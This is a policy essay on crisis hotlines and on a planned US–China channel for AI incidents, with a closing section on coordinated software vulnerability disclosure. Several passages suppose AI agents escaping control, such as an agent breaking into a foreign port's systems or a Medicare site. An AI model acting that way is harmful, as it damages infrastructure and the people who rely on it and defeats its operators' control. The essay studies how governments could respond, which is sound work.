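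Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That December, Hammer reported that the year's notices from Russia would probably be less than a tenth of the 2019 total. But Russia and the United States continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches and to exchange test messages. A year later, Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*, described the center as still exchanging notices at all hours, including some about cyber incidents.

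### The cyber hotline and the 2016 election

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed in June 2013 on three communication channels for cyber incidents. The two countries' cyber response teams would exchange technical information. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would also carry messages about cyber incidents, and senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct line for dangerous situations. Engineers, watch officers and political advisers each had their own channel, so technical questions could be handled without involving senior officials.

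The best-documented use came on 31 October 2016, after US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was interfering in the American presidential election. According to press accounts collected by VOA, Washington sent a message through the centers using a template designed for crises. NBC Philadelphia quoted part of the message, which said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace, and added, "We will hold Russia to those standards."

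The US Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, only three of them substantive. The first American message referred to the scanning of state election systems, and a later one added technical details. Russia denied any connection with the activity and said it had also been a victim of some of it.

The exchange had little demonstrable effect. Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September, and on 7 October the national security adviser, Susan Rice, had given the Russian ambassador a written warning about economic consequences. The hotline message therefore added little to what Moscow knew. Rice told the committee that using the line was not an escalation and that it addressed Russia's frequent complaint that Washington was not raising such matters through the official channels. Removing that excuse was useful, but much less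 so than stopping an operation would have been.

The message itself was also disputed. Emptywheel's *One Day after Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of Red Phone Call* (2016) quotes a passage in which an intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" and set no clear limit, and that the Russian reply was non-committal. The blog post objected to the leak, since a government will write less frankly if it expects its messages to appear in the news.

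Investigators later found no evidence that anyone had changed votes, but nobody has shown that the message was the reason. On 29 December, Obama authorised sanctions over the interference. The hotline carried the messages as intended, but it could not settle the two governments' disagreement about who was responsible, and no hotline can.

### Lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a line between their leaders, a line between their defence ministries and a forum for naval and air officers. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered in two crises. The first followed the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake. President Bill Clinton did not speak to his Chinese counterpart, Jiang Zemin, until a week later.

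The second crisis began on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island with 24 crew. During the first hours, the Americans could not reach anyone with authority. Other accounts describe the US ambassador in Beijing telephoning officials who did not pick up, so it is less certain that anyone tried the leaders' line.

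The Defense Telephone Link dates from 2008 and connects the Pentagon with China's defence ministry. Karson and Koh report that setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice. That is workable for planned conversations between ministers, but two days after a collision at sea the crisis may have passed or grown much worse. One proposal for US–China reporting of AI incidents allows 48 hours in total for sending a notice, the same time it takes to arrange a call.

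According to Karson and Koh, China left the link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China never formally suspended the link. But its foreign ministry publicly cancelled several sets of military talks in response to the visit, which is consistent with Karson and Koh's account that the link became unusable for a time.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers and said that Beijing had declined. China's defence ministry confirmed that it had refused and said that the American action had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks.

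The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 created the forum in which naval and air officers meet periodically to discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate safely near one another. The agreement does not provide a phone number for emergencies. It had been in force for three years when the aircraft collided near Hainan. China cancelled the meetings, along with other talks, in August 2022, and the two sides resumed the meetings in April 2024.

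One possible reason for the silences is that refusing a call is an easy way to show anger, especially on a line so rarely used that a refusal makes news. Officials may also be afraid to speak before the leadership has decided what happened. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to routine communications without constant supervision from above.

Some Chinese analysts have raised the more principled objection that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer. The argument has some logic, since people take more risks when they expect protection. But it applies less well to accidents that neither side wants to repeat, and AI incidents would often be accidents of this kind.

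China does send notices that it has planned in advance. It exchanges military data and launch notices with Russia under standing agreements. In July 2026 it warned several countries before testing a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). A government can prepare a notice of its own test weeks ahead, but it has to answer a call about an accident before its officials have agreed what to say.

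### Contact lists at the UN and the OSCE

Most pairs of governments have no hotline and could not justify the cost of one. The United Nations has a directory of cyber contacts for them instead. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 report by government experts. States agreed in 2022 to create the directory, and it opened on 9 May 2024.

Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024) counted 92 states in the directory at its launch. By October 2025 more than 120 of the UN's 193 members had joined, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). Governments could not use the directory to find contacts in the remaining 70 or so.

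Under draft specifications from the OEWG (2023), the UN working group that designed the directory, a state could name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. Each contact could be an office or a particular person. An office is safer, because a named official will eventually go on holiday or change jobs. An entry could include a telephone number, an email address and working languages, and members would read it on a password-protected website.

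In June 2024, the UN's disarmament office sent the first "ping", an email asking each contact to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A first simulation exercise followed in March 2025. In its final report that July, the working group called for both kinds of test to continue regularly. Dominioni notes that states had still not agreed on a standard form for messages, although the disarmament office had circulated an example. Without an agreed form, a contact in a hurry has to work out what to ask and how to word it.

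The interval between tests matters because contact details go out of date without anyone noticing. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, it lasts on average for half the interval before the next test reveals it:

average undetected fault = time between tests ÷ 2

A fault on the line between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers goes unnoticed for an average of one hour. In a contact directory tested every six months, the average is three months, and a government that needs the faulty entry before the next test will discover the problem during its own emergency. Monthly tests would reduce the average to about two weeks with very little extra work. Testing by email shows that somebody reads the inbox within a day, but not that a warning will reach anyone who can act on it.

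Listing two contacts should help. If each answers four in five urgent calls and they fail independently, the chance that neither answers is one in 25. But in a small state, the same person may be responsible for both. Vanuatu raised this problem at a UN meeting in July 2026, recorded in *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The same few officials there handle the directory entry, a separate network for cybercrime and the links between cyber response teams. Vanuatu asked for clear guidance on which channel serves which purpose. An additional directory for AI incidents would give these officials another channel to monitor.

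Other states at the meeting disagreed more about how much to expect of the directory than about its value. Argentina said that connection tests would not be enough and that states also had to feel confident using the directory. Australia warned against overwhelming contacts with requests or creating unreasonable expectations of a reply. The EU thinks the directory is most useful where governments have no other contact, and does not want it to replace channels that work, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

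For AI incidents, a more serious gap is that private companies cannot use the directory to find the right official abroad. States, including China and the United States, responded cautiously to a proposal to give companies their own contact points. A developer that discovers a break-in by its agent would therefore have to go through its own government or, like OpenAI, find an address on a website.

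The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, started earlier, agreeing on a first set of voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and adding more in 2016. Each state is to name a contact point, confirm the details every year and report any change within 30 days. Members also undertake to arrange rapid communication between policy officials, so that serious concerns can go beyond technical staff.

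States have been slow to use the OSCE arrangement for actual incidents. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the first notification came seven years after the first measures and concerned the SolarWinds attack in late 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to a widely used program for managing networks, so organisations in many countries installed it themselves. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence. An OSCE notice about the attack would help warn governments that might also be victims, but it would be an awkward way to share evidence that the attacker should not see.

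### Whether hotlines prevent escalation

The existence of a working hotline does not show that it has prevented a war, although governments often credit hotlines with doing so. To show that a message changed a decision, a historian needs to know what the recipient would have done without it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers reduce the risk of accidental conflict, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Gottemoeller is a former US arms control official who worked with these notices, so she knows the system unusually well and may be somewhat attached to it.

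An early message on the leaders' line had a small but definite effect. On 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were heading there only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. The explanation therefore reached a third government that might have misread the flight, although nobody can say whether Egypt or the Soviet Union would otherwise have responded with force.

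Officials at the American center are proudest of a message from 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow just as the United States was raising its forces' alert level. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent word through the center that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Russia did not respond with an alert of its own. But Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, has recalled giving Putin a similar assurance by telephone that day, so it is impossible to tell how much effect the written message had.

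A failure in 1995 may be better evidence, because it shows what happens when a warning doesn't reach the right people. Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the officers who watched for missiles. They detected the launch, Russian forces went on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That can't be proved, but it is likely, since the center was inside the defence ministry.

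The 1999 and 2001 crises with China, however, both ended without fighting even though nobody answered the phone, because diplomats eventually found other ways to communicate. A hotline was therefore not essential to avoiding war, although an early conversation might have shortened the 2001 dispute, in which the American crew went home after 11 days. Comparing crises with and without hotlines would not show how much hotlines help either, because governments build and use them when the danger already seems high.

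The record suggests that hotlines help mainly when both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding and the sender knows something the recipient needs. The 2016 exchange suggests that they do little about deliberate acts. Hotlines should suit many AI incidents fairly well, because a government whose company has lost control of an agent will usually want others to know that it did not order an attack. The recipient will want to know this too, but may not believe the message.

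Regular use also seems to matter. The US–Russian centers kept exchanging tests through the worst period in relations for decades, while the Chinese lines, which officials rarely used, fell silent when relations soured. The comparison is imperfect because Washington and Moscow both had treaties to carry out and large nuclear arsenals to worry about. Even so, routine traffic reveals faults early and makes answering a normal part of somebody's shift instead of a political decision. A channel for AI incidents would also need routine traffic, such as findings about flawed code, because serious incidents should be too rare to keep its staff in practice.

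Whether the host should be civilian or military is less clear. Karson and Koh recommend civilian agencies, because military contacts may be among the first that an angry government cuts. Events in 2022 and 2023 fit that view. But the Russian end of the most reliable line has been in a defence ministry since the 1980s, and the Norwegian notice of 1995 got stuck in a civilian ministry. The host's closeness to the people who might misread the event probably matters more. For an AI agent in a foreign network, those people would usually work in a cyber response team.

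The American center deals with this partly through its staffing. Its director comes from the State Department, and the deputy is a senior military officer who can judge what a notice means and knows whom to alert. For AI incidents, Karson and Koh similarly suggest pairing a diplomat in charge with a deputy from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

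## The planned United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The agreement followed a gap of more than two years in their official talks on AI. By early December the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or which events they would use it for.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

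That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their officials never held a second round of the Geneva talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found the long gap remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved the most advanced systems. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

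Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side at first confirmed this only informally. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Karson and Koh report that he expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

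*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that the United States and China were planning the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in Manhattan on 20 September. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) placed the AI discussions within wider consultations on trade and called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

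Bessent proposed at the meeting that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced one shortly before midnight that day, and the Chinese government followed the next day. Their claim may still be strictly correct, because the two governments issued separate statements and do not appear to have published a signed joint text.

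### Two versions of one agreement

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages of both statements. The passages differ in only a few words.

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
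| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term. But the Chinese statement and the state news agency's report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), use "AI" throughout.

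Trump treats the two terms as synonyms, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could therefore argue that a stray coding agent is not superintelligence. A sentence stating that both terms cover the same systems would rule out that argument.

Neither statement names an office, sets a deadline or requires a reply. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They have not explained which channel they would use to warn each other about a military AI system.

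### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. The governments also planned to exchange good practice in testing models.

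*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a plan in which each side would warn the other about its own models. This makes clear which government should send the warning when a company runs the model itself. The plan works less well for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government would have no logs of the attack and might not know it had happened.

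A week after the speech, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient would have to do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that Bessent had said beforehand that the American side would consult China about superintelligence there and hoped to build a warning channel. The Shenzhen meeting was therefore probably the exchange that both governments had promised for November. No separate session of the dialogue that month is publicly known.

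The summit's known results were limited. Trump said the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

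Neither Trump nor Bessent is reported to have announced anything about the channel's staff, threshold or procedures. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A standing dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has published two designs that could fill these gaps. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both. The broader one, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes regular meetings with four functions. To see what each function would contribute, suppose that an AI agent run by a Chinese company gets into the computers of an American port and the cranes stop.

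1. Shared definitions would settle beforehand whether such a break-in counts as an AI incident.
2. Routine exchanges about risks, past incidents and domestic rules would tell American officials which Chinese agency supervises the company.
3. Notification procedures would fix who contacts whom, and how.
4. Consultation and review afterwards would let both governments work out what went wrong and correct the procedure.

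A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cyber security specialists and people from industry, and would cover military and civilian matters. There is a strong case for including industry because the company, not the government, would hold the agent's logs. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels.

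Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the maritime agreement, even though China broke off its meetings for a time. They conclude from it that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something. Their design is somewhat at odds with the advice to keep the scope narrow, since a dialogue on definitions, regulation, cyber security and military AI would have many more subjects to disagree on than one on ships and aircraft.

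### A notification line

Karson and Koh propose a smaller, voluntary line between civilian agencies for sharing urgent technical facts. They would limit it to discrete events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response. This would exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. The line would cover the stopped port but not the Medicare break-in, which didn't call for a response on that scale.

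The channel would cover incidents that neither government wants, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and accidental effects across a border. Officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy. Attacks clearly attributable to a state would be handled elsewhere.

Three tiers would determine when officials use the line and how they handle each case. Karson and Koh's preview of the design does not define the tiers, but it borrows the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. The tiers may well follow that distinction, with routine exchanges at the lowest level, notices of particular incidents above that, and emergencies that need a coordinated response at the top. If so, the lowest tier would also help keep the line in working order, because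 Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency traffic for that purpose. Officials could report a Medicare-sized event as part of that traffic.

They suggest a standard template for the message. The two governments could build it from the OECD's reporting framework, the public AI Incident Database and a classification of AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

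| | Standing dialogue | Notification line |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Agree on terms and procedures, and review incidents | Pass on urgent technical facts |
| Time of use | At scheduled meetings and after incidents | During an incident, with routine exchanges in between |
| Participants | Civilian and military officials, cyber specialists and industry | Civilian agencies |
| Likely weakness | Either government can cancel meetings during a dispute | Nobody has to send a notice or answer one |

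Karson and Koh suggest placing the line inside the dialogue or next to it. The dialogue would give the line's staff agreed definitions, and the two governments could use the line between meetings.

### Possible host agencies

Karson and Koh would put the State Department in charge of the American side. The department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and they expect its new Bureau of Emerging Threats to deal with models that have advanced cyber abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US AI institute, would supply technical knowledge and contacts with developers.

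China's foreign ministry would be the State Department's natural counterpart, but it lacks technical expertise. Karson and Koh would therefore pair the ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, which would put the line closer to technical staff. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and they advise dealing with it in its state role.

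Different offices negotiated the agreement. Bessent runs the Treasury, and He Lifeng has been China's lead trade negotiator. Their political influence probably helped secure agreement on the channel. But a finance ministry has less experience of exchanging security notices at any hour, and linking the channel to trade negotiators would make it easier to suspend in a trade dispute.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process" unless the agencies chosen can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. American officials also change with each administration, as the lapse after Geneva illustrates, so both governments have reason to name permanent host agencies while the people who made the agreement are still in office.

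### The argument for the channel

The case for the channel as a way to prevent a clash rests on four premises:

1. One government could mistake the other's AI failure for an attack.
2. A message could reach it before it acted on the mistake.
3. Somebody at the other end would answer.
4. The recipient would believe what it heard.

If any of them fails, the channel might still help technicians repair the damage, but it would not do much to prevent a confrontation.

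### Mistaking an accident for an attack

If investigators traced the port intrusion to a server in China, American officials would probably suspect a Chinese state operation first. The US government has already accused Chinese state hackers of preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a future conflict. Karson and Koh worry that officials could misread an accident without a dedicated line. Their example is a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once.

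However, there is no publicly known case of either government mistaking an AI failure for an attack by the other. Governments usually take days or weeks to decide who was behind an intrusion, and they seldom respond with force, so ordinary diplomacy would often have time to work. The danger would be greater if the port stopped during a military standoff over Taiwan, when officials might feel they could not wait.

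Both governments appear to take the possibility of an accident seriously. Karson and Koh note that Xi has called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, and has recently singled out "technological loss of control". China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a visit to China two weeks before the May summit, in which American researchers made a similar case while discussing loss of control with Chinese counterparts. The first premise is therefore plausible, though no real event has tested it.

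### Arriving in time

A government can share information about an incident only after learning of it. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Chinese rules also call for rapid reports, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A report to a New York state office would still have to reach Washington, and then Beijing. By then an agent could have finished its work several times over, even if the developer had noticed the incident immediately, which OpenAI did not do in the Medicare case.

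Karson and Koh concede that both countries' reporting systems are underdeveloped and that poor information could cause confusion. They would start building the channel anyway because this will take time and AI risks are growing quickly. Their argument is stronger if the victim can use the channel to ask questions, much as WHO can ask a state about a suspected outbreak. The port's staff would notice the stopped cranes within minutes, and an American duty officer could immediately ask Beijing about them.

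China may be able to answer such a question fairly quickly. Since November 2025, its cyber security rules have required network operators to report significant incidents within one to four hours, depending on the type of operator. But these rules mainly cover damage to an operator's own network. A company whose agent has damaged someone else's network abroad might not think to report it, so the regulator would have to ask.

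### Getting an answer

Previous hotlines between Washington and Beijing went unanswered in several crises, and a new one could fail the same way. To prevent this, Karson and Koh propose a narrow remit, frequent routine use and civilian hosts. Kelly and colleagues also want the two governments to get used to talking before the first AI crisis, when neither side has anything to explain.

Civilian hosts may offer less protection than Karson and Koh hope. When China retaliated for Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also suspended non-military talks on climate change, drug control and the return of illegal migrants. It could suspend a civilian AI line in a future dispute. Routine use looks like the better safeguard, because a government that cut off a service its own technicians rely on every week would immediately disrupt their work.

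Another difficulty is that the channel is voluntary, so a government can ignore a message without breaking a promise. Making it compulsory would probably drive both governments away, but they could accept a smaller duty to acknowledge each message within an hour, and let the duty officer do so without asking a superior. The sender would then know that the message had arrived, and the receiving government would not have admitted anything about the incident.

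### Being believed

A government that had attacked the port on purpose would also have good reason to call it an accident. American officials would therefore doubt a Chinese explanation, and some already distrust Chinese models. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American explanation.

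Karson and Koh's answer is to limit messages to technical facts. The port could use a list of network addresses, or instructions for shutting the agent out, without accepting Beijing's account of why the agent was there. It could also compare this information with its own logs, although checking a claim from a rival government is a larger problem. Xiao similarly argues for practical cooperation on the assumption that distrust will continue.

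Incidents involving military systems would be harder to report. Trump and Xi have agreed that AI should not launch major military action by itself. If an AI system did so, a government that reported a malfunction would be admitting that it had broken the agreement, but if it kept silent, the other side would be left to assume that a human had given the order. Karson and Koh's civilian line would not resolve this problem, but Godek and Elmgren's military subgroups would at least give the two governments a place to discuss it before such an incident.

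A rough calculation shows how the last three premises combine. Suppose that an AI failure has been mistaken for an attack, and that the chances of a timely message, an answer and belief are each 80%, given that the earlier steps succeed. The channel then corrects the mistake in

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about half of cases. If the chance of an answer falls to 30%, the result drops to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.192, or about one in five. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the governments should spend their effort on the weakest step, which on past form is getting an answer. Even one success in five might justify a small staff and a secure connection.

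### Concessions, chips and copied models

Some Americans fear that Beijing would demand something in return for taking part. Karson and Koh say it has done so with earlier bilateral mechanisms. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, so that neither can treat taking part as a favour. They see signs of this in the American reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model, which also alarmed Chinese specialists.

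The events of 2026 give some support to their view. The Manhattan talks left out chip controls, and China agreed to the channel within a week anyway. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States extended the controls to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. But agreeing to a channel in principle required Beijing to give up almost nothing. It could still demand more in return when the two sides negotiate hosts and thresholds, because Washington will then have more to lose from a breakdown.

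Chinese objections to the controls are partly a bargaining position, but they also reflect suspicion of US motives. Chinese state media and commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argued that Washington sought the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They predicted that it would tighten its controls on China and that new curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. In this view, the channel is a way for the United States to watch a competitor it is trying to hold back.

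American supporters of the talks have given some grounds for this suspicion. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument could help win over sceptics in Congress, but it does little to reassure Beijing. Karson and Koh's rule that the channel should give neither side an unequal advantage would help only if both governments limited their messages to what the recipient needs to protect itself.

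The United States has its own grievance over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, 12 days before the Manhattan talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as cyber security, despite the accusations of theft.

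Distillation is a weaker objection to the channel than it seems, because copying a model this way takes a very large number of its answers, and an incident notice would contain only times, addresses and a description of what happened. Theft of a model's weights would be harder to handle through the channel. Karson and Koh want it to cover theft by third parties, but American officials who suspected a Chinese company would be unlikely to ask Beijing for help before they had ruled out its involvement. They might use the channel later, if criminals obtained the same weights and began attacking both countries.

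Other governments would gain little directly from a channel between the United States and China. Karson and Koh would start with these two leading AI powers because more members would bring higher costs and competing agendas, but they would leave room for others to join. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further in October, calling for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, a country like Australia would do better to copy whatever message template the two governments adopt than to wait for an invitation to join.

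## Sharing software vulnerabilities without spreading them

The details people need to fix a software flaw can often help attackers exploit it. To fix a weakness in one of its servers, for example, a hospital needs to know which product and function are at fault, but an attacker could start work from the same information. Cyber agencies cannot remove this conflict, but they can limit the harm by controlling who learns the details and when.

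A flaw in one organisation's website, as in the Medicare case, is fairly easy to keep secret because only one recipient needs the details. When a flaw is in shared software, thousands of owners in many countries have to act, and the sender does not know most of them.

### From discovery to publication

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and both keep quiet until a fix is ready. American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies set out good practice together in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). In outline:

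1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, or to a national cyber response team that can act as go-between.
2. The maker replies within two or three working days and judges how serious the flaw is.
3. The maker writes a fix and lets the finder check that it works.
4. The maker releases the fix, tells customers what to do and publishes a numbered record of the flaw.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system assigns numbers to software flaws. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) reports that nearly 300 organisations, including device makers and security firms, could issue CVE numbers in 2023. A Japanese agency and a Brazilian hospital can use a number such as CVE-2025-53770 to confirm they are discussing the same flaw without sending each other attack code.

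The agencies advise makers against long embargoes, as the periods of agreed secrecy are called. Somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime, and every extra participant is another possible leak. If each of n participants independently has a chance p of leaking, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at an illustrative 1%, that is about 10% for ten participants and 63% for a hundred.

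### One flaw, from contest to repair

A 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents, shows how the procedure can fail. The dates come from The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025), Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) and CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025).

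| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrates the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft sends notices to security companies in its advance-warning programme |
| 7 July | Earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft later found |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases fixes for CVE-2025-49704 and CVE-2025-49706 |
| 18 July | One group starts using the flaws to spread ransomware |
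| 19 July | Microsoft publicly confirms the attacks |
| 20 July | The US cyber defence agency, CISA, issues a public alert |
| By 22 July | Microsoft has released stronger fixes for all supported versions, covering CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771 |

The fixes of 8 July did not stop the attacks, so customers who installed them promptly may have wrongly believed that they were safe. With the new CVE numbers, a foreign agency could tell its hospitals exactly which update to look for. The later update did not secure servers that attackers had already entered, because the attackers had been stealing the servers' cryptographic keys, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

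Microsoft also published the name of a file that the attackers left behind, spinstall0.aspx. Defenders can search for that file in minutes, and attackers learn almost nothing from its name. Governments can often share such signs of intrusion widely while keeping the method of attack between whoever found the flaw and the software's maker.

### Rules for passing a warning on

Response teams label their messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST, a worldwide association of such teams, maintains. The label tells recipients how far they may pass a message on:

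- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation, with people who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** adds clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing with other defenders, but not on public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

The labels have no legal force of their own. A team that ignores one mainly risks being left out of the next warning.

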